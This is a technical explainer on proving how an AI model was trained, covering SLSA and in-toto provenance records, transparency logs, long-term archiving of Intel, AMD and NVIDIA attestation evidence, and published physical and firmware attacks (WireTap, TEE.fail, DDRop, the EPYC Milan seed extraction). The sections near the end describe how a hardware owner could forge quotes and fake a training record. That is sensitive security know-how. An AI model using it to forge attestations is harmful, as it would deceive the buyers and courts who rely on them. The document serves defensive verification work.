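| `builder.id` | Everything the consumer must trust to run the build and record it honestly | The measured VM image |
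| `builder.version` | Versions of the platform's components | GPU driver, VBIOS and processor firmware |
| `metadata` | An identifier and the start and finish times | Run and boot number; times from the VM's clock |
| `byproducts` | Other files that may help with debugging | Hash of the training log |

SLSA treats external parameters as untrusted, so consumers have to check every one and should reject any they don't expect. This is easier when there are few of them, so the firm can keep its learning rate, batch size and other settings in one file and record the file's hash. The nonce belongs there too if the sampler derives its seed from it.

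SLSA doesn't require consumers to check the internal parameters field, because they already trust the build platform. For a training claim, the prover operates that platform and could put a second learning rate or an extra data path in the field, which standard tools skip. The buyer should insist that the field is empty or that the measured image fixes its contents.

The dependency list has a similar weakness, because SLSA requires only a "best effort" at completeness, even at its highest build level. That may be enough for a software build, but a buyer who paid for a model trained only on licensed text needs to know that nothing else was used. Only the measured image can establish this, by blocking the network or hashing everything the program reads. SLSA recommends that the builder's identifier lead to a page explaining how complete each field is, and the firm should promise there that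 the dependency list is complete.

SLSA also requires consumers to accept only specific pairs of signer and builder. For example, Google's key can sign for Google's build service, but GitHub's key can't. The firm's run key is new at every boot, so buyers can't list it in advance. They have to work out the pair from the quote, which contains the machine's measurements and a hash that covers the run key.

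### Long runs, many checkpoints and large datasets

A SLSA record describes one execution by one builder, with one start and one finish. A training run lasting weeks may span several boots, and the developer may fix a bug in the script halfway through, which changes the image and therefore the builder.

Each stretch of training between two saved checkpoints is better treated as a separate build. The later checkpoint's statement lists the earlier checkpoint as a dependency, along with the hash of the earlier checkpoint's statement. SLSA's dependencies field is meant for this kind of tracing. If the image changed in the second week, the buyer finds two builders in the chain and has to approve both.

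With one statement per checkpoint, the firm can record the checkpoint's step number in an extension field, which SLSA allows if the field's name starts with the vendor's name, as in `firm_step`. A single statement with ten checkpoints as subjects would be shorter, but the subject field has no place for a step number, and all ten would appear to have the same inputs. The firm could instead list the intermediate checkpoints as byproducts, but SLSA advises against using that field for every intermediate file.

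SLSA expects one entry for each dependency, but a web-scale dataset can have many millions of documents. The firm can instead enter the whole dataset once with its multiset hash, since the digest field accepts any algorithm name. With a 2,048-bit prime, the hash takes 512 hexadecimal digits. Standard tools won't be able to calculate this hash, so the page for the build type has to define it.

A dataset from several publishers could have one entry per publisher. Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry offers a way to produce these entries even when the program shuffles all the records together. It labels every record with its source and keeps a separate running sum of hashes for each source. At the end of a pass, each sum should equal the digest that the publisher signed. Sentry's 64-byte (512-bit) digests are too short, though, because Wagner's generalized birthday attack would find a collision in a sum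 of that length in roughly 2^45 steps, which is within reach of an ordinary cluster. The multiset hash or a much longer sum would be safer.

### Where to put the hardware evidence

Anybody can generate a key pair on a laptop, write the name of the firm's image in `builder.id` and sign the result. The run key's signature is credible only because the quote ties that key to the measured VM, so the record has to give the buyer the quote or a link to it.

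SLSA has no field for an attestation quote. The closest is `builderDependencies`, which is for things that don't affect the build but may affect the security of the record. An extension field would also work, although standard tools ignore any they don't recognize. Either way, the firm should be careful about adding a second signature from its ordinary release key, because a tool that trusts that key would then accept the statement without checking the quote.

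The firm can embed the evidence, link to it by hash, or publish a verifier's conclusion about it.

Embedding the evidence keeps everything in one file but makes that file larger. SLSA's `content` field uses base64, which turns three bytes into four characters, and the envelope then encodes the whole statement in base64 again. If the evidence for one boot is 50 KB, it takes up 89 KB in the envelope. The 30-day job takes 33.9 days in confidential mode and saves about 814 hourly checkpoints, so their statements would contain 72 MB of mostly identical evidence. Everyone who receives a statement also receives the certificates that identify the individual GPUs.

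A link needs only a name, a hash and a location, and all the checkpoints from one boot can share the same link. The hash prevents the firm from substituting different evidence later. But if the evidence file disappears, the signature is useless, so the firm should deliver the file with the envelope.

With either method, if the firm generates a fresh quote for each checkpoint and puts the hash of the finished statement in the quote's report data, the statement can't include the quote or the quote's hash, because the quote doesn't exist yet when the statement is hashed. The firm can deliver the quote separately or have it cover the checkpoint's manifest instead of the statement.

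The third method is a verification summary, in which a verifier signs a statement that the evidence passed. SLSA recommends a format for this but doesn't require it. The buyer doesn't need to understand TDX or NVIDIA's certificates, and the firm can keep its hardware identifiers private. But she has to trust the verifier, and she can't apply a stricter policy afterwards. Arni (2025), writing for the build service garnix, describes a system that attests a build's inputs, dependencies and output together with the VM's boot measurements. Users check the dependencies' reports themselves, so that they can set different policies if, for instance, an attacker has compromised one of the systems. The same argument applies to a checkpoint. If Intel announces a firmware flaw in March, a summary from January will still show that the machine passed, while a buyer with the raw quote can look up the firmware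 version and decide for herself.

A link to the raw evidence is the firm's best default. The firm can also publish a summary as a separate statement about the same manifest.

### Which SLSA level applies

SLSA grades builds in separate tracks. In the *Build* track, level 1 requires a record of how the publisher built the package, level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign that record, and level 3 requires a hardened platform. All three levels assume that the machine running the build can be trusted.

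SLSA's *Build Environment track* is supposed to close that gap:

- Level 1 requires signed provenance for the disk image that the build starts from.
- Level 2 adds a signed report of how the machine booted, for example from a virtual TPM. The consumer still trusts the cloud operator.
- Level 3 adds evidence from the hardware. In practice, according to the draft, this requires a confidential VM with SEV-SNP or TDX. The draft also warns that a paravisor may leave some of the operator's code in the trusted computing base.

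Nobody can formally claim any of these levels yet. SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 of its specification without the track, which it continued to develop. In late November 2026, SLSA still described the track as a draft whose requirements were "subject to significant change".

The firm wouldn't qualify even for level 1 of the draft track, because every level above zero requires a hosted build platform, and the firm rents a VM and runs the job itself. For the same reason, it gets only level 1 in the Build track, despite having most of the hardware evidence that the draft track requires for level 3. A commercial fine-tuning service could get its customers' runs to level 3 in both tracks if it met level 3 of the Build track, published signed reference values for its images, and checked each VM's hardware evidence before giving it a job. The draft doesn't yet set requirements that the developer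 with 128 servers could work towards, because its section on distributed builds contains only the word "TODO".

The buyer would also learn less from a level 3 label than from the quote. The draft treats the platform's management software as trusted at every level because that software checks the attestation, but in a training claim the prover may be running it. The label doesn't guarantee a confidential VM either. A proposed revision of SLSA's *Build Environment track* strongly recommends one at level 3 but accepts a TPM. The revision also adds a useful requirement that the results of checking the machine go into the build's own provenance.

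SLSA mentions hardware checks during a build only as a possible level 4, but researchers have gone further. *Attestable builds* (2025) describes software builds in confidential VMs where the consumer trusts only the hardware, not the build service or the cloud operator. In *Attestable Build Chain*, Muto and Suzaki (2026) attest the build environment first and then what happens during the build.

### Atlas's pipeline and its records

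Atlas, the closest thing to a complete publishing system for machine learning, uses C2PA manifests instead of in-toto or SLSA statements. News organizations and camera users adopted C2PA to document where photographs came from and how they were edited. The format was easy to extend, but existing tools for creating model manifests automatically were poor, so Spoczynski and colleagues wrote their own library.

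The system has three parts. An attestation client runs in a container beside the training job and follows it through Kubeflow, a tool for managing machine-learning pipelines. It gets TDX evidence from a separate service and includes hashes of that evidence in each manifest it signs. A transparency log stores the manifests. It is a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's log, and rejects any manifest whose signature or measurements fail a check. Finally, a verification service examines each input before the pipeline uses it:

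1. It checks that the expected parties signed the record and that the file matches its reference hash.
2. It checks the hardware evidence to confirm that the expected system carried out the expected operations.
3. It follows the file's history back as far as the verifier's policy requires.

The service remembers earlier results and checks only what has changed.

Atlas added less than 8% to training time in its two fine-tuning trials, mostly by generating manifests. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to half. These figures are preliminary, aren't broken down by job or machine, and come from trials without confidential GPUs, so the firm can't use them to estimate the overhead for its own run.

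For simplicity, the prototype puts the verification service in the same container as the client. That works for rejecting bad inputs in a pipeline, but a buyer needs a verifier outside the prover's control. Atlas's records make undeclared dependencies detectable, as Spoczynski and colleagues say, but only for files the client observes. If a script downloads data over a connection the client doesn't monitor, the manifest will omit that data and still look complete.

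The firm would do better to start with in-toto, because more software can read it. Spoczynski and colleagues themselves suggest in-toto for setting rules about who performs each stage. atlas_cli, which appears to come from the same project, now supports in-toto's envelope, according to its *Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) Implementation*.

### What a transparency log adds

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't alter existing ones unnoticed. The entries form a Merkle tree, and the operator signs the root. To prove that a statement is in a log with a billion entries, the firm needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Anyone who saved an older root can ask for a similar proof that the new tree still contains everything in the old one.

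The log prevents the firm from giving two buyers different histories of the same checkpoint or quietly withdrawing a statement, and it gives outside evidence of when a statement existed. It doesn't check whether an entry is true. Atlas's version checks signatures and measurements, but the buyer then has to trust its operator.

The log is most useful for revealing discarded attempts, such as repeated restarts from step 3,000. Guo and colleagues can store their records on a server that nobody has to trust, because a missing record leaves a gap in the graph. But no later record refers to a discarded attempt, so its absence wouldn't show in the graph.

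To expose such attempts, the measured program should send each statement to the log and wait for a signed receipt before it writes the checkpoint to the host's disk. If the host blocks the message, it never gets the weights and can't find out whether that attempt was any good. The host also can't forge the receipt if the image contains the log's public key. A buyer who searches the log for the job's hash will find every attempt.

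Publishing the full statement reveals the dataset's hash. A competitor who suspects that the firm used a certain dataset and has a copy can hash it and compare. Guo and colleagues avoid this by combining the dataset's hash with a random value, called a salt, and recording only the result. The firm can do the same and give the salt to its buyers, or it can log only a hash of each statement. If it logs only hashes, though, a buyer couldn't search the log for discarded attempts.

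### A complete statement and how to check it

Here is the statement for the firm's final checkpoint, assuming one boot and an ordinary file hash for the dataset. The listing shortens every hash and omits the https prefix required in the identifiers and the download location.

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "manifest.json", "digest": {"sha256": "9c1e..."}}
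  ],
  "predicateType": "slsa.dev/provenance/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "firm.example/attested-finetune/v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "config": "sha256:41d7...",
        "nonce": "e05b..."
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "base-model", "digest": {"sha256": "7a30..."}},
        {"name": "dataset", "digest": {"sha256": "c6f2..."}}
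      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {
        "id": "firm.example/train-image/b82d...",
        "builderDependencies": [
          {
            "name": "evidence",
            "digest": {"sha256": "2f94..."},
            "downloadLocation": "firm.example/evidence/2f94..."
          }
        ]
      },
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-17/boot-1",
        "startedOn": "2026-01-10T09:00:00Z",
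        "finishedOn": "2026-01-10T22:29:00Z",
        "firm_step": 9750
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The builder's identifier ends with the hash of a file that lists the expected measurements. The evidence file contains the quote, its certificates, the event log, the GPU reports, the public half of the run key, the nonce and the job description.

An ordinary signature check starts with a key that the consumer already trusts. The buyer has no such key, so she starts with the hardware and works towards the checkpoint:

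1. Check the quote and the GPU reports against the acceptance policy.
2. Recompute the report data from the nonce, the run key, the GPU reports and the job description, and compare it with the quote.
3. Verify the envelope's signature with that run key, and check that the content type is the one for in-toto.
4. Read the bytes just verified. Check `_type` and `predicateType`, and confirm that the evidence hash matches the file used in the first step.
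5. Confirm that `buildType` is familiar and that `builder.id` leads to the measurements in the quote. Find out who reviewed that image.
6. Confirm that the external parameters are the configuration and the nonce, with nothing added, and that both match the evidence file.
7. Compare the base model and dataset hashes with the job description and with the hashes their publishers posted. Reject any dependency the policy doesn't allow.
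8. Hash every file of the delivered model, compare the results with the manifest, and compare the manifest's hash with the subject.
9. Check the proof that the statement is in the log, and search for other attempts at the same job.

The second and third steps are easy to get wrong. Gan and Ghodsi describe how Sigstore packages an envelope with the certificates or public key for checking it. The firm could take the evidence from an honest run, write a new statement about a different checkpoint, sign it with a key from a laptop, and put that key in the package. A verifier that checks the quote and the signature separately will accept the forgery, because the quote is genuine and the signature matches the supplied key. A verifier that uses only the key covered by the quote will reject it.

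## Keeping an archived attestation checkable for years

Chip makers designed attestation to help a verifier decide whether to trust a machine with data or a key right now. After that decision, the verifier no longer needs the quote. A training statement has to remain checkable much longer, because the buyer of the 8-billion-parameter model may have no reason to doubt the statement until a lawsuit five years later. By then some certificates may have expired, vendors will have withdrawn files she needs, and somebody may have broken the security of the processor that signed the quote.

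Someone checking an archived attestation years later has to determine whether the evidence was valid when the machine produced it and whether somebody could have forged it since. Files saved at the time can show whether it was valid. Forgery is harder to rule out because neither an Intel quote nor an AMD report contains a date, so a forgery made in 2030 can look exactly like a genuine quote from 2026.

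### Intel's status labels

When Intel fixes a security flaw in the firmware behind TDX, it starts a TCB recovery. It releases the patch, raises the patched component's security version number, and issues new certificates and status files so that verifiers can tell patched machines from unpatched ones. According to Intel (2020), the machine's certified key also depends on its version numbers.

A status file lists combinations of version numbers, newest first, each with a label. The verifier reads the machine's version numbers from its certificate and quote, then finds the first entry that the machine meets or exceeds in every component. A sample file from Intel has two entries that differ only in the version of the enclave that certifies quoting keys. Version 11 is labeled "UpToDate" and version 5 is labeled "OutOfDate". A machine with version 10 doesn't meet the first entry but does meet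 the second, so it counts as out of date.

Of the seven labels, "Revoked" means the machine is not trustworthy. Four others are for machines that may need different settings or extra protection in the guest software, and one of these four also marks the machine as out of date.

The label depends on when and how the verifier asks. Intel gives machine owners 12 months to install patches before its default status files take a recovery into account. A verifier that doesn't want to wait can request "early" files instead. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives these dates for three recent recoveries:

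| Recovery | In the early files from | In the default files from |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Suppose the firm trained on 10 January 2026, on a TDX machine with every patch from August 2025. That day the machine was up to date under both the early and the default files. A month later Intel disclosed flaws in the TDX module that let software read and write outside the intended memory, and the early files began to mark the same quote as out of date. The default files will keep passing it until February 2027. A buyer should use the early files, since the firm benefits from the more lenient default files.

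She can't wait until the dispute to do this. According to Scott_R_Intel's *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Intel's service supplies status files for any recovery between the default and the newest, but returns the error "410 Gone" for older ones. It will therefore stop supplying the files for recovery 20, the strictest available on the day of the run, in February 2027. Intel also stops giving a processor any positive result in the newest files after its servicing lifetime ends, so a live check in 2031 could fail for that reason alone.

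Status files typically expire after 30 days. Intel describes how machine owners can download the old files the day before a recovery and rely on them while they patch. That is sensible for a data centre, but a buyer who receives archived files should compare the files' issue date and recovery number with Intel's published dates.

### AMD's certificates and NVIDIA's revocations

AMD's certificate service offers only certificates and a revocation list for each processor generation, with no status labels. AMD announces fixes in bulletins, and the verifier has to work out from the report whether the machine had them. Version numbers aren't always enough to tell. According to AMD's bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, a December 2025 firmware package for EPYC 7003 processors left the boot loader's version number unchanged. The bulletin lists a separate platform information bit for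 the fix. An archive of an AMD report should therefore include the bulletins current at the time.

AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) gives each chip's certificate a seven-year lifetime. AMD makes the certificate on request and doesn't store a copy, so a buyer whose certificate has expired can request a new one for the same chip and firmware for as long as AMD runs the service. But every chip certificate has the serial number zero. Standard revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, so AMD's list can't single out one compromised chip.

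The identity key built into an NVIDIA GPU can never change, according to Gu and colleagues, so a firmware update can't replace a stolen one. NVIDIA withdraws an unsafe driver or VBIOS version by revoking the certificate behind its RIM. An OCSP reply shows whether the certificate has been revoked, but a reply requested today gives its current status, not its status on the day of a run five years ago. Each reply is signed and includes its own date and period of validity, according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, so the firm can keep one from the day of the run.

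| Item | Lifetime | If nobody saved it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's root certificate | Until the end of 2049 | Easy to find |
| Intel's intermediate certificates | About 15 years | Easy to find |
| Intel's certificate for one machine | About 7 years | Intel may no longer issue it for old firmware |
| Intel's certificate for signing status files | About 7 years | Intel may have replaced it |
| Intel's status files | Typically 30 days | Gone once the default moves past that recovery |
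| AMD's root and intermediate certificates | 25 years | Easy to find |
| AMD's certificate for one chip | 7 years | AMD makes a new one |
| NVIDIA's OCSP reply | Stated in the reply | A new reply gives only the current status |
| NVIDIA's RIM certificates | Stated in the certificate and in NVIDIA's token | The RIM Service may still have the file, perhaps with a revoked certificate |

A certificate's expiry doesn't by itself make old evidence false. The buyer needs to know whether each certificate was valid on 10 January 2026, but an ordinary verifier checks whether it is valid today. NVIDIA's tools, for example, report an error for any expired certificate. She needs a verifier that accepts a date as an input, or an offline computer with its clock set back to that date.

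### The EPYC Milan key seed

Even a complete set of certificates from the time leaves open whether someone forged the report later. AMD's versioned keys were supposed to limit this danger. Each processor contains a secret seed, and when it starts it derives a signing key from the seed and the firmware's security version, s, a number from 0 to 255. In simplified form, it computes

   K_s = H(H(…H(seed)…)), with H applied 255 − s times

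where H is a hash function. Version 7 takes 248 hashes and version 8 takes 247. Someone who steals the value for version 7 can hash it once more to get the value for version 6, but would have to run the hash backwards to get version 8. A flaw in old firmware should therefore never expose the key of a patched machine. (The processor repeats the calculation for its boot loader, its SEV firmware and its microcode.)

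All of this depends on the seed staying secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. Anyone with a chip's seed can compute the chip's key for every firmware version, including versions AMD has yet to release. They can then sign a report with any measurements, any report data and a list of fully patched firmware. AMD's service will supply a genuine certificate for the key, so the forged report will pass every check.

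Shen and Qin reported the first part of their attack in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD replied that the second part needed no response because it depended on the first, which AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls a legacy attack that firmware has blocked since 2021. AMD's position is reasonable for an owner who wants a secure server, but it doesn't help a buyer when the prover is the server's owner. A dishonest owner can reinstall the old firmware, and the extracted seed defeats the versioned keys that would have let an outsider detect this.

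The attack requires administrator control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which a cloud VM customer doesn't have. But a forger needs only one Milan server, and it doesn't have to be one used for training. A buyer can recognize reports from Milan chips because the chip's certificate contains a product name such as "Milan-B0". She should give such a report almost no weight if it has no independent date and the prover could have had a Milan server.

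### What to save, and when

A timestamp rules out forgeries made after its date. A timestamping service receives a file's hash, adds the current time and signs the two together. This proves that the file existed at that time, so a forger who got the attestation key later can't have made it.

The nonce limits how early the quote could have been signed. Suppose the firm took its nonce from a public randomness beacon at 08:55 on 10 January 2026, finished training at 22:29, and got a timestamp at 22:40. If the hardware and its keys were sound, the processor must have signed the quote between 08:55 and 22:40. The nonce alone would not rule out a later forgery, because old beacon values are public and a forger in 2030 could copy the one from that morning.

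The firm should do the following on the day of the run, apart from the last step:

1. **Save the evidence and the collateral.** Collateral means the certificates, revocation lists and status files needed to check a quote. The firm should get both the early and the default files from Intel and store each response exactly as it arrives. Intel sends the certificates for checking a status file in the response's header, so a script that saves only the body will lose them. For the GPU, the firm needs the report, its certificates, both RIMs and the OCSP replies.

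2. **Save what the vendors don't supply.** This includes the disk image, its build instructions, the expected measurements, the acceptance policy and the verifier program itself. By 2031 the libraries needed to rebuild the image may have vanished, and without the image nobody can say what a measurement stood for.

3. **Store the verifier's signed result.** NVIDIA's tokens record the status and expiry date of each RIM certificate. NVIDIA publishes the key for checking these tokens at a web address, and the firm should save the key as well. It should also save the document that defines the token's fields, since some of these are temporary. Kostal and colleagues' proposed format for combined Intel and NVIDIA results, for instance, is a draft that expires in January 2027.

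4. **Hash everything into one list.** The list must include the training statements. If the firm timestamps only the quote, someone who obtains the run key in 2029 can sign a new statement about a different checkpoint, and the old quote will support it.

5. **Get two independent dates.** The firm sends the list's hash to a timestamping service and to a transparency log. Either operator could help the firm to backdate a record, but then the other's date wouldn't match. The firm saves the log's proof and signed root in case the log shuts down.

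6. **Give the buyer a copy.** She should check the hashes and dates when she receives it, while she can still ask for missing files.

7. **Renew the timestamp.** The timestamping service's certificate will expire too, and its signature algorithm may become breakable. Before then, somebody has to get a new timestamp that covers the old one. If the hash function is the weak part, they have to hash all the files again with a stronger function, because a forger might be able to construct a different file with the old hash.

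Renewing the timestamps also protects the vendors' signatures. Intel's certificates use 256-bit elliptic-curve keys and AMD's root uses 4,096-bit RSA. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could break both and forge new signatures, but a chain of sound timestamps would still show which signatures existed before then.

An archive needs the raw evidence as well as the verifier's result. Intel's verification library had a fault that could leave some TDX advisories off the list it reported. The status label was still correct, but a buyer who had agreed to accept only certain advisories could have accepted a machine she meant to reject. Intel fixed the library in late 2025, and if she has the quote and the status file, she can rerun the check with the corrected version.

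### A dispute in 2031

Suppose that in 2028 researchers disclose a flaw that exposes the signing keys of the processor model the firm used. In 2031 a publisher sues the firm, alleging that it trained on the publisher's books. The firm's training statement contains the hash of a dataset that doesn't include those books.

| Date | Event | Firm archived and timestamped everything | Firm kept only the quote and statement |
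|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2026 | The firm trains the model | Two outside parties record the archive's hash | The files have no independent date |
| 10 February 2026 | Intel discloses the TDX module flaws | The saved status file still gives January's label | Intel's early files now mark the machine as out of date |
| 10 February 2027 | Recovery 21 enters the default files | The buyer has January's files | Nobody can download January's strictest files |
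| 2028 | Researchers disclose the key flaw | A new forgery would lack the 2026 date | Anyone with a vulnerable server can forge a matching quote |
| 2031 | The publisher sues | The publisher must argue that the firm cheated by January 2026 | The publisher can argue that the firm forged the quote after 2028 |

Without the timestamp, even an honest firm can't show that its quote is genuine, because someone with a stolen key could have made an indistinguishable one in 2029, using January's beacon value and a new run key. Status files saved without a timestamp would show how Intel rated those firmware versions in January 2026, but a forger could have put the same versions in the fake quote.

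Because of the timestamp, the publisher has to claim that the firm knew of the flaw two years before researchers disclosed it, and exploited it before 22:40 on the day of the run. That is possible but much harder to believe. A timestamp from 2027 would also have been early enough to answer this argument, but one from 2029 would be too late.

### Flaws that are older than their disclosure

A timestamp can't rule out that someone exploited a flaw before it became public. The TDX module flaws that Intel disclosed in February 2026 were already present when the firm did its run, even though the status file showed the machine as up to date that day. The buyer has to judge whether the firm could have found and used them a month before Intel disclosed them. Intel's tables list every flaw by processor, so she can see which ones are relevant. Of the six entries in recovery 20, for example, four affect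 fourth-generation Xeons.

The Milan attack shows how uncertain the cut-off date can be. AMD asked Shen and Qin to keep the first part secret until 12 May 2026, but they had reported it four months earlier, and it built on a flaw that AMD had listed in a bulletin in 2021. Somebody else could have found the same attack at any time between 2021 and the disclosure date. A Milan report with a timestamp from 2025 is much better than one without, but a buyer with a lot at stake should want other evidence too.

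A timestamp can't rule out forgery by an attack that was already public on the day of the run. In October 2025 researchers used physical access to a server to forge a TDX quote that passed as "UpToDate", and according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, no TCB recovery can fix the weakness. If the firm owned its server in January 2026, the timestamp shows only that any such forgery happened before 22:40.

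## When the prover owns the hardware

Chip makers designed confidential computing for a customer who rents a server and doesn't want to trust the company that runs it. That company has little to gain from tampering with its own machines, and it would lose customers if anyone found out. But a firm making a claim about its training run may have trained the model on a server in its own office. In that case the prover has physical access to the hardware and could profit from a forged quote.

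Encrypted memory protects against somebody who removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere. But according to *Proof of Cloud*, chip makers explicitly exclude active tampering with a running server from their threat models, and their attestation reports give the buyer no evidence of where the server is.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe this kind of tampering using equipment that cost them less than $1,000. They cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000, and people used to argue that such tampering needed a well-funded laboratory.

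### Three attacks in one year

All three attacks use a memory interposer, a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory modules and observes or alters the traffic between them. The attacker must also control the server's operating system. An outsider would have to break into both the building and the software, but the owner already has access to both.

| Attack | Target | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Chip makers' response |
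|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An attestation key and forged SGX quotes | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | TDX quotes with any contents, accompanied by another computer's GPU evidence | Intel: out of scope; AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | $159 in parts | A false launch measurement in a TDX report | The researchers informed Intel and AMD before publishing |

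The WireTap researchers observed encrypted memory traffic and extracted an SGX attestation key "from a machine in fully trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, this took less than 45 minutes. The researchers then used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX for privacy, and received the secret seed that its members share. Around the same time, another group published Battering RAM, a $50 device for DDR4 servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a dishonest cloud provider could use it to compromise attestation and put backdoors into protected workloads. Among Intel processors, both attacks were specific to third-generation Xeons, which predate TDX.

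TEE.fail extended the threat to TDX a month later. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 among the DDR5 platforms concerned. From a fully updated machine, Chuang and colleagues stole the key that certifies Intel's quoting enclave, and they used it to vouch for signing keys of their own. They could then sign a quote with any contents on any computer. One of their forged quotes contained nonsensical measurements and still passed as "UpToDate", according to the forum post, which gives the attack time as about 15 minutes. (A report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls it a three-minute attack.)

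The researchers also presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran a notebook server and a chat interface with no hardware protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys, the same kind of key as the run key, from OpenSSL while it was running in a confidential VM.

TEE.fail's device only read memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down to do so. DDRop runs at full speed and discards selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. De Meulemeester and colleagues used it to make a VM under their control report the launch measurement of a legitimate one. This worked even in TDX's stronger memory-protection mode, cryptographic integrity, so a buyer can't solve the problem by requiring that mode. In the default mode, they could also switch somebody else's confidential VM into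 debug mode, read its memory and restore its original state. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read from it.

### What the memory encryption lacks

WireTap and TEE.fail worked because a server that writes the same data to the same address twice produces identical encrypted bytes. An observer can't read the data directly but can see when a value recurs. While an enclave computes a signature, the pattern of recurring values can reveal its private key.

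DDRop exploits the lack of freshness, a guarantee that memory contains the latest value written to it. Old data still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't detect that it is out of date.

Chuang and colleagues describe the repeating encryption as a step back from SGX on personal computers. Intel accepted it to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Ensuring freshness at that size also takes a lot of extra memory. If a processor kept an eight-byte counter for every 64-byte block, for example, 1 TB of memory would need 125 GB of counters, which the processor would also have to protect. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine, so servers already in use will have this weakness for as long as they run.

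### A quote for a run that never happened

Suppose the firm has trained its 8-billion-parameter model on pirated books, using ordinary, unprotected machines. It has promised the buyer a model trained only on 52,000 licensed records. It also owns a TDX server and has extracted that server's certification key.

The firm can now create a run key on a laptop and sign a quote that contains the approved image's measurements and a hash covering the run key. It can get a real report from any genuine GPU, using the nonce the buyer expects. It can then sign a training statement that pairs the hash of the licensed records with the hash of the model trained on the books.

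The buyer's checks all pass even though no confidential VM ever booted. The certificates lead back to Intel and NVIDIA, the platform is up to date, the measurements match, and the run key in the quote verifies the statement. The defence against a borrowed GPU report fails because it relied on a measured program fetching the report from its own driver, and no such program ran.

With DDRop, the firm could boot an altered image and have the hardware report the approved image's launch measurement. The processor's own quoting system would sign the result, so the firm wouldn't need to steal a key, and revoking stolen keys wouldn't stop the forgery.

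On an AMD server, the firm could do an honest run, extract the run key from memory and use it to sign a second statement about a different checkpoint. A fresh hardware report for the released checkpoint guards against this, unless the firm also forges the report, for instance with the software-only attack in *Mior*.

The developer with 128 servers could sign every quote with a single stolen key, but the quotes would all trace back to the same processor. If the buyer rejects duplicate processors as well as duplicate GPUs, the developer needs 128 stolen keys. Stealing them at 15 minutes each would take 32 hours, which would add little to the cost of training a 70-billion-parameter model.

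The buyer can check the training without trusting the hardware by repeating part of it. The buyer could ask for all ten of the firm's checkpoints, choose two neighbouring ones at random, and rerun the steps between them on the licensed records. If the firm trained on the books throughout, the result will be far from the later checkpoint. If it used them in only one of the ten stretches, a single rerun has a one in ten chance of testing that stretch.

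### Why the chip makers call this out of scope

Intel says that TEE.fail "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel, AMD and Arm had all responded to Battering RAM in the same way. AMD does sometimes fix out-of-scope flaws. In December 2025 it released firmware against another attack that required physical access, calling the update defence in depth. There is no comparable fix for the memory encryption on existing chips.

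For a cloud customer, the chip makers' position is reasonable. The forum post describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. Anyone installing an interposer there would have to get it past all of these, and several people would probably notice. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. They list three ways to get the single brief period of physical access that DDRop needs: staff with access to the racks, tampering during delivery and compulsion by law enforcement.

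A firm that owns its server already has physical access to it. Chuang and colleagues argue that server processors rely on the operator for physical security, even though many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. They demonstrated the problem on BuilderNet, an Ethereum system that uses Intel TDX, where a dishonest operator could trade ahead of users without being detected. A firm that makes a claim about its own training run is in a similar position, since it operates the machine and could profit from cheating.

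Blockchain networks had the most experience with this situation, and they stopped relying on quotes alone. WireTap recommended that networks require further permission before they trust a machine. According to the forum post, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had such controls or added them. A buyer should do the same. A quote from the firm's own server still protects against honest mistakes and against employees who can't open the machine, but it protects only weakly against the firm itself.

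### Proving where the machine is

If the server is in the data centre of a company with no stake in the claim, the firm can't easily reach its memory. *Proof of Cloud* proposes a way to prove this, called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). For a customer who rents a whole TDX server, it works as follows:

1. The provider certifies the TPM chip in each of its servers.
2. When a server starts, Intel's measured-launch feature records the host's firmware, kernel and virtual TPM program in that chip.
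3. The chip releases the virtual TPM's signing key only if the measurements are correct.
4. The confidential VM puts a hash of the key's public half in its TDX quote.
5. The verifier checks the provider's certificate and Intel's signature, and confirms that the boot measurements in the TPM's report and the quote agree.

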